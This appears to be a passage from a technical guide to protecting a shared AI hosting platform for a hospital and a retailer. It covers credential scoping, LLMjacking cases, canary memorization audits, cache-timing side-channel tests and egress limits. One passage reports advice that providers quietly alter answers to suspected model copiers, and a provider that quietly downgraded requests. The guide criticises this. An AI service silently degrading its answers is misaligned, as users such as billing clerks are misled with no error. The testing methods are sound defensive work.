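Suppose an expensive code normally applies to 4% of notes, or 20 a day. The daily count has a standard deviation of about 4.4, so an alarm set three standard deviations above average goes off at 34. An attacker who adds ten false codes a day would usually stay below that and could produce 3,650 wrong bills in a year. If a clerk also checks 20 randomly chosen notes each day, the chance of finding at least one false code is about 33% on the first day and 94% within a week. The random check is the better safeguard here, as long as the clerk codes each note before seeing the model's code.

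A model's provider can also damage the integrity of predictions. NSA, CISA and FBI advise AI companies to "subtly alter responses" to users they suspect of copying a model. This may spoil a copier's training data, but a hospital suspected by mistake would get wrong codes with no error message. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic changed course in June 2026 after criticism for quietly downgrading certain requests to its most capable public model.

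A refusal is much safer for the hospital than a silent change, because a clerk can code a refused note by hand. The hospital's contract should require the provider to return an error when it won't answer normally, and to name the model that produced each answer.

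## A worked protection plan and its tests

The controls so far fit a small hospital that shares a platform with similar hospitals, but tenants often differ much more. The example below is an invented platform that serves a large hospital, a retailer and the company that owns the base model the hospital and retailer both use. The traffic, prices and retention periods are also invented, but the file sizes come from the earlier calculations.

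| Party | What it puts on the platform | Daily use (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 1 million reports of 16 kB each, and a 66 MB adapter that suggests billing codes | 2,000 reports in a nightly batch |
| Model company | A private base model with 70 billion parameters, 140 GB | None |
| Retailer | Instructions for a customer service assistant, and public product pages | 100,000 customer messages, each answered at once |

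A fourth organization, the operator, runs the machines. The hospital and the model company don't want it to read their data.

### The control table

| Asset | Owner | Boundary | Key holder | Readers | Writers | Retention (invented) | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reports | Hospital | Quarantine store; a new virtual machine for each day's files | Hospital | Parsing and cleaning programs | Hospital's record system | 30 days after the cleaned version passes its checks | A malicious file exposes one day's reports |
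| Training set | Hospital | Separate store; a whole server during training | Hospital | Training job | Build job, after a person approves | As long as an adapter trained on it is in use | Poisoned reports or wrong labels |
| Checkpoints and gradients | Hospital | The training server and its own store | Hospital | Training job | Training job | 7 days after the adapter's release | A forgotten copy |
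| Adapter | Hospital | Confidential virtual machine with one whole GPU | Hospital | Hospital's serving program | Training job, after review | 3 months | Memorized text in a stolen copy |
| Base weights | Model company | Confidential virtual machines with whole GPUs | Model company | Approved serving and training programs | Model company | Until the company withdraws the version | Forged attestation |
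| Hospital's requests and KV caches | Hospital | Same machine as the adapter | Nobody; temporary keys stay in protected memory | Hospital's serving program | Hospital's software | Until the answer is complete | A bug in the serving program |
| Predicted codes | Hospital | Hospital's own accounts system | Hospital | Clerks and accounts staff | Serving program; clerks who correct a code | As billing law requires | A wrong code that nobody checks |
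| Retailer's instructions and product pages | Retailer | Retailer's own folder | Operator | Retailer's serving program; anyone, for the product pages | Two named editors | Until replaced, plus one old version | A false refund rule |
| Retailer's chats and KV caches | Retailer | Confidential virtual machine with four whole GPUs | Nobody; temporary keys stay in protected memory | Retailer's serving program | Shoppers | 5 minutes after the last message | One shopper's text in another's answer |
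| Retailer's chat log | Retailer | Retailer's own log store | Retailer | Named support staff | Serving program | 30 days | Card numbers that shoppers type in |
| Operations log | Operator | A separate section for each tenant | Operator | Operator's engineers | Gateway | 90 days | Times and volumes reveal activity |

### Why the rows differ

The raw reports and the training set both rate high for confidentiality, but the parsing program should be able to reach only that day's 2,000 reports, in case it opens a malicious file. The training job reads all one million reports, so it gets a whole server with no other tenant's programs running on it. Serving gets only a single GPU, because someone who broke in during a batch would find just that night's reports and the adapter.

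A checkpoint can reveal as much about patients as the finished adapter. Nobody needs the checkpoint once the adapter works, so the hospital deletes it after a week.

The adapter and base weights have to be on the same machine, but neither owner should hold the other's key, so each runs its own key service. The hospital replaces its adapter every three months so that deleted reports stop affecting the codes. The base model was not trained on these reports, so it can stay in use for longer.

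With a million reports, the adapter has about 8 bytes of capacity per report, a tenth of what the small hospital's adapter had. That average is a poor guide to whether the adapter has memorized a history that doctors pasted into ten reports, so the adapter keeps its high rating.

The retailer's chats alone would rate moderate, and a GPU partition would be enough to protect them. But the same machine also holds the model company's private base weights, which rate high, so the boundary must be strong enough for the weights. If the base model were published, the retailer could use cheaper machines.

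The serving program can erase the cache for a hospital report as soon as it has answered, but it has to keep the cache for a retailer's chat until the next message. The hospital's software can also remove a patient's name before sending a report, whereas a shopper asking about a late parcel has to give an address or an order number.

Billing law determines how long the hospital keeps its codes, while the retailer needs its chat log only to settle complaints. The operator can keep its own log longer because it contains no text.

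**Product pages and instructions.** Anyone can read the product pages on the retailer's website, so the operator's default encryption is enough for them. The instructions aren't very secret either. The greater danger is that someone changes them, since one false refund rule would reach every shopper, so the retailer lets only two people edit them.

### What uniform maximum protection would cost

Suppose a GPU that can hold the base model costs $5 an hour, and each request that needs two approvals costs $20 in staff time. Under uniform maximum protection, hospital training, hospital serving and retailer serving each get a permanent eight-GPU server, and two people must approve every request to see or change anything. The figures below are invented annual costs.

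| Item | Matched plan | Uniform maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's serving | One GPU, 7 hours a day: $12,775 | Eight GPUs, all day: $350,400 |
| Retailer's serving | Four GPUs, all day: $175,200 | Eight GPUs, all day: $350,400 |
| Hospital's training | Eight GPUs, 136 hours a year: $5,440 | Eight GPUs, all year: $350,400 |
| Approvals, 250 days a year | 2 a day: $10,000 | 40 a day: $200,000 |
| Storage, key services and ordinary processors | $30,000 | $30,000 |
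| **Total** | **$233,415** | **$1,281,200** |

Uniform protection costs about 5.5 times as much. Most of the extra money pays for idle GPUs, so the ratio would fall to 3.1 if the retailer were busy enough to need eight GPUs anyway. Confidential computing adds little to the difference, because both plans use it and it slows well-configured software by only a few percent.

A server of its own would prevent neighbors from watching the hospital's activity through shared hardware. But that leak reveals much less than a stolen adapter would, and $337,625 a year is a lot to pay to close it. The extra approvals might even do harm, because people who approve 40 requests a day may stop reading them.

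"Maximum" also has no single meaning for some settings. Deleting the operations log after a day would reveal less about the tenants but remove the evidence needed to investigate an attack.

### One credential for one asset of one tenant

AWS has published a pattern that covers half of this. Pelts and Fox, in *Implementing SaaS Tenant Isolation Using Amazon SageMaker Endpoints and IAM*, describe three arrangements for serving models to several tenants:

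| Arrangement | Shared between tenants | What limits access |
|---|---|---|
| Silo | Nothing | Each tenant's program has its own role, which can call only that tenant's model |
| Pool | Gateway, program and serving machines | A temporary session with a tenant tag, which must match the model's file name |
| Bridge | Gateway and program | The same kind of session, whose tag must match the name of the tenant's own serving machines |

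In the pool and bridge arrangements, the shared program creates a new session for every request and tags it with the tenant's identifier. AWS refuses any call where the tag and the name differ, so the operator doesn't have to write a new role for each tenant. But the shared program can create a session for any tenant, so an attacker who takes it over can presumably choose the tag.

The silo arrangement is safer for this platform. Its main drawback is that it requires separate serving machines, but the hospital and the retailer need those anyway. Pelts and Fox warn that the management work grows with every tenant, so a platform with 200 small shops might sensibly choose one of the other arrangements.

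A tenant tag still lets one hospital credential open everything the hospital owns. The plan therefore adds a second tag for the asset:

1. A program proves its identity to the operator's identity service. The training job, for example, proves that it is the approved program on the approved server.
2. The service issues a short-lived session with two tags, here "hospital" and "training set".
3. The data store compares both tags with the labels on the file and allows only an exact match. A rule that accepts any name starting with "hospital" would also let in a tenant called "hospital2".
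4. The hospital's key service makes its own check, including attestation, before it releases the key for that one asset.

An attacker who copies the session out of the job can download the encrypted training set but can't get the decryption key. Separate credentials don't protect the training machine, which has the decrypted reports and the base weights in memory, so the job still needs its dedicated server and restricted network.

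| Stolen credential | Rows of the control table within reach |
|---|---|
| One administrator key for the platform | All 11 |
| One key for everything the hospital owns | 6 |
| A session for one tenant and one asset | 1, still encrypted |

Staff permissions need the same separation. The hospital employee who edits the key service's policy can't open the data store, and the employee who approves a training set can't release an adapter. The operator's administrators can start and stop machines but can't create sessions with a tenant's tag. By contrast, Nanos and colleagues found that on one cluster they tested, a single key belonging to the provider gave administrator access to every server without a password.

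### Stolen service credentials

Credentials that can only send requests to a model are valuable to thieves, even though they don't give access to stored files. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which Google Threat Intelligence Group published with Mandiant, Google's incident response business, describes criminals who run models at other companies' expense. Muncaster reports in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026) that these criminals use stolen model keys, service account keys, GitHub tokens and active login sessions, and sometimes exploit flaws in the software that routes requests to models.

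Stolen access to a model can run up large bills quickly. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes one case with more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours. In another, a reseller shifted almost $1 million in model costs to a victim while charging its own customers about $60 a month for unlimited use. Several victims had never turned on the model service that the thieves used. According to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, many providers don't limit how many tokens an account can use.

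These cases come from Google's own investigations, so they establish that the attacks happen without showing how common they are. They are still a good guide to setting limits. 500,000 calls in eight hours is 62,500 an hour:

| Tenant | Limit (invented) | Time before the thief reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 2,400 requests a day | 2.3 minutes |
| Retailer, daily limit | 120,000 requests a day | 1.9 hours |
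| Retailer, hourly limit | 10,000 requests an hour | 10 minutes |

The retailer needs the hourly limit because its normal traffic is heavy and because a daily limit alone would let a thief use up the day's allowance by mid-morning, leaving shoppers without an assistant. Google recommends restricting each key by model and usage, setting spending caps, and treating any unauthorized activation of a model service as a critical incident.

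Even with limits on spending, a thief with a stolen key could send the hospital's adapter 2,400 prompts a day to look for memorized text about patients. The key should therefore work only from the hospital's network and only for that adapter.

One attacker repeatedly created service accounts, used them briefly and deleted them, while monitoring the victim's bill. Short-lived credentials give little protection against someone who can create new ones, so no program that handles data or answers requests should have permission to create accounts.

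### What NIST's overlays add

NIST plans overlays that adapt its general security controls to AI for five uses: generative models, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. The most recent overlay text, *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), is a January outline for predictive models. NIST intended to publish a full draft by the end of June, but in October its project page still had only the outline.

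The outline works through 11 controls as examples and lists nearly 50 more for possible inclusion. Four of the 11 bear directly on this platform:

| Control | What the parties would do | How they would test it |
|---|---|---|
| AC-06, least privilege | Give every training job, serving program and monitoring program its own identity, limited to specific data, models and machines | Forbidden reads |
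| CM-02, baseline configuration | Record the versions and settings of the models, data pipeline and serving software | Build the test tenants from the same record |
| SC-07(10), prevent exfiltration | Stop users from extracting the model or its training data | Planted records and the egress trial |
| SI-04(02), real-time monitoring | Track every use of the datasets and models | Check that each test sets off an alert |

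The outline only partly fits the plan. It assumes that losing the system's data would do moderate harm, but the hospital's training set is rated high. It also applies the exfiltration control only after training, because ordinary IT methods may prevent theft before then. The hospital should apply the control during training too, because the training machine is the only one that ever holds all million reports. The outline also covers predictive models, while the retailer's assistant and the base model under the hospital's adapter are generative. Until NIST publishes the generative overlay, both tenants can use the predictive outline as a checklist but shouldn't treat it as a standard they have met.

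### First test: forbidden reads between two test tenants

The operator creates two test tenants with the same scripts it uses for real ones. Each tenant gets fake versions of the hospital's six assets, with a unique marker in every file, and six credentials, one per asset.

The testers then use each of tenant A's six credentials to try both to read and to change all six of B's assets and A's other five. All 6 × 11 × 2 = 132 attempts must fail. The testers repeat the attempts with B's credentials, because a mistake may affect only one direction. They also make one permitted request with each credential. If those requests fail too, the network may be down, so the 132 refusals don't show that the protections work.

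The testers should send requests directly to the data store, model registry, key service and monitoring system, because a dashboard may not show everything its key can read. On an InfiniBand network, they should also use the standard diagnostic programs to list the machines they can detect, as Nanos and colleagues did.

Nanos and colleagues also offer a free program that takes a few minutes to compare a cluster's software with the earliest safe versions. It can try a known container escape too, using an image that only records whether its code ran. The program covers a small part of their audit, so a clean result doesn't replace the 132 attempts.

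### Second test: planted records

The next test measures how much the adapter has memorized. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, planted random secrets in training data and then checked how highly the trained model ranked each one among all the secrets they might have planted:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the planted record)

The hospital could invent patients and give each a random four-character code made from 16 letters, which allows 16⁴ = 65,536 codes. After training, for each invented patient, a program computes the probability the adapter assigns to every possible code in that patient's report and sorts the codes from most to least probable.

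| Rank of the true code | Exposure | Chance of ranking this high without memorization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 in 65,536 |
| 64 | 10 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 32,768 | 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 65,536 | 0 | Certain |

An attacker who guesses codes in the order the adapter ranks them finds one with an exposure of 10 on the 64th try. Ranking detects weak memorization that wouldn't show up in the adapter's ordinary answers. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) compares probabilities this way for the same reason.

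Memorization depends on both the number of copies and the amount of other data. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, a translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs completely memorized a number planted four times. Smart Compose, which finishes sentences in Google's email service, trained on about a billion word sequences, and the exposure of a phrase planted 10,000 times reached only 10. Both models were older and much smaller than the hospital's, so the hospital has to measure its own adapter.

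It could plant reports for 100 invented patients once each, for another 100 four times each and for a third 100 ten times each. These 1,500 reports are 0.15% of the training set. They should have correct billing codes so that they don't teach the adapter wrong ones. If the training job scores only the answers, not the report text, some of the secrets have to go into the answers, or the test will miss what the adapter can memorize from them.

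Carlini and colleagues trained a separate test model, but Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) recommend planting records in the run that produces the final model, so that the test measures the model people will use. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, they planted 3,000 invented texts in a set of company emails, held back another 3,000 for comparison and tuned a 12-billion-parameter model with an adapter. The strongest tests used unusual texts that a language model had written with its randomness turned up. Entirely random tokens were often harder for the adapter to learn.

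For the 100 patients planted once, the hospital might accept the adapter if at most one has an exposure of 10 or more. An adapter that had memorized nothing would fail this test about 0.5% of the time. If the hospital's adapter fails, the hospital should remove more duplicates or train with differential privacy before any clerk uses it. The patients planted ten times show how much the adapter could memorize about someone whose history doctors keep pasting into new reports.

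An exposure score means little without the number of candidates. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) compares each planted text with 256 alternatives, so the maximum score is roughly 8. With 65,536 candidates, a true code with the same score ranks 256th. In *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* (2026), three memorization tests could disagree about the same tuned model, so the hospital should also run a membership attack and prompt the adapter to complete planted reports.

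Mitchell and colleagues call a clean result "necessary but often insufficient". They also found that invented texts from a tuned model can reveal its training records, though much less than the model itself does. If the hospital uses its adapter to write sample reports for engineers, it needs to test those reports before sharing them.

### Third test: the cache

Sun and Xiao note that systems often separate accounts from each other but not the users within an account. The testers therefore check the separation between the hospital and the retailer, and also between two of the retailer's shoppers.

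*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) uses a statistical test to check whether users share a cache. The test starts by assuming that they do not. In the first set of trials, one user sends a new random text and another user then sends the same text. In the second set, the other user sends a text that nobody has sent before. If the assumption is right, the response times in the two sets should follow the same distribution.

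The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares them. For every time *t*, it takes the share of responses in each set that arrived within *t*, and finds the largest difference:

D = max over t of |F₁(t) − F₂(t)|

Suppose 60% of responses to repeated texts arrive within 50 milliseconds, compared with 20% of the others. D is then at least 0.40. With 250 trials in each set, chance alone produces a D above about 0.146 only 1% of the time, so the testers would conclude that the users share a cache.

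Each trial needs a new text because every probe leaves its text in the cache. The testers should run the same test within one conversation, where the retailer's cache is supposed to work. If they can't detect cache hits there, finding none between tenants isn't evidence that the tenants are isolated. They should also time listeners, the short requests queued just behind the probe.

More than half of the services in the 2025 audit returned the server's own timing with each response, often in undocumented fields. The gateway should remove this timing data and the cached-token counts.

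### Fourth test: the egress trial

The testers put a 65.5 MB file of random bytes on the hospital's serving machine and try to get it out through model answers, logs, backups, shared storage and requests for web addresses. The file is the same size as the adapter, and random bytes don't compress, so the testers have to move the full amount.

| | Hospital | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal answers per day | 2,000 × 256 bytes = 512 kB | 100,000 × 1 kB = 100 MB |
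| Daily limit (invented) | 2 MB | 200 MB |
| Time to send the adapter | 33 days | 7.9 hours |
| Time to send the base model, compressed to 35 GB | 48 years | 175 days |

Each tenant needs its own limit on outgoing data, because a limit that suits the retailer would let the hospital's adapter leave within a working day. The retailer's machine never holds that adapter, and a limit of 200 MB a day is low enough to protect the base weights.

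The hospital passes if the transfer stops at a total of 2 MB across all routes and an alert reaches a person within 15 minutes. The testers should run one trial on a weekend, without warning the people who answer alerts.

### Fifth test: deletion, including backups

For the last test, the hospital asks the operator to delete 20 of the invented patients whom it planted ten times.

1. Before the request, the testers confirm that the patients' reports appear in the raw store, the training set and at least one backup. Otherwise the test could pass because the reports never got there.
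2. After the deadline, they search every live store. They look for record numbers and hashes as well as names, because the cleaned reports have false names.
3. They restore the oldest backup on an isolated machine and try to open the reports.
4. They restore the oldest backup of the key store and confirm that it no longer contains the patients' keys.
5. After the next quarterly training run, they measure the patients' exposure in the new adapter. About half should score below 1. If most still score 10, the training job has used an old copy of the reports.
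6. They check that the old adapter and its checkpoints no longer load anywhere.

Staff often skip the third step because restoring a backup takes hours, but no other step tests what an attacker with a stolen backup would find.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Some faults appear only occasionally, such as a serving program that gives one shopper another's answer when it is very busy. Suppose the operator sends 300 marked messages under heavy load and every answer goes to the right person. If the true rate of mix-ups is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing such a clean result is:

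(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The test therefore rules out only mix-up rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. At 1%, the retailer would have 1,000 mix-ups a day. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives the approximate upper limit on the rate at this confidence level. To rule out a rate above one mix-up in 100,000 messages, the operator needs about 300,000 clean trials, or three days of the retailer's traffic.

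The calculation works only if the trials are independent. Sending the same forbidden read 300 times tests one access rule, and the result will probably be the same every time. The testers learn more about access rules from 132 different attempts than from thousands of repeats. To test for mix-ups, they should vary the load, message length and time of day.

### Common failures and how they show

| Failure | How it shows |
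|---|---|
| One administrator key opens all assets | A single credential succeeds at many of the 132 forbidden attempts, or the access log has the same identity in unrelated stores |
| Staff copy production logs into training | Marked chats that nobody approved for training have high exposure in the next model |
| The operator rates an adapter like its public base model | The adapter loads without any request to the hospital's key service, or sits in a folder that every tenant can read |
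| The dashboard separates tenants but the data behind it don't | A direct request to the monitoring system returns the other test tenant's markers |
| A backup of the keys outlives the data | Deleted reports open after a restore |
| Someone steals a model key | Requests come from a new network, or charges appear for a service that nobody turned on |
| The operator sets up test tenants more carefully than real ones | The test tenants' settings differ from those of the hospital or the retailer |

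When another company trains the model, the tenant can't inspect the training set, so copied logs are hard to spot. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) describes a way to check from outside. The tester opens an ordinary account, uploads documents with a hidden marker, asks questions that make the service use them, and consistently rewards one unusual kind of answer. If a later model prefers that kind of answer whenever the marker appears, the company has probably trained on private documents. The retailer could do this with a few invented customers if it starts before the next training run.

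On platforms that offer published models, it is easy to mistakenly rate an adapter the same as its base model, because the adapter is small and often sits in the same folder as files that anyone may download. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) reports that models tuned with adapters for 20 passes through a set of names and identity numbers memorized them about as readily as fully tuned models, so an adapter's design doesn't make it safe.
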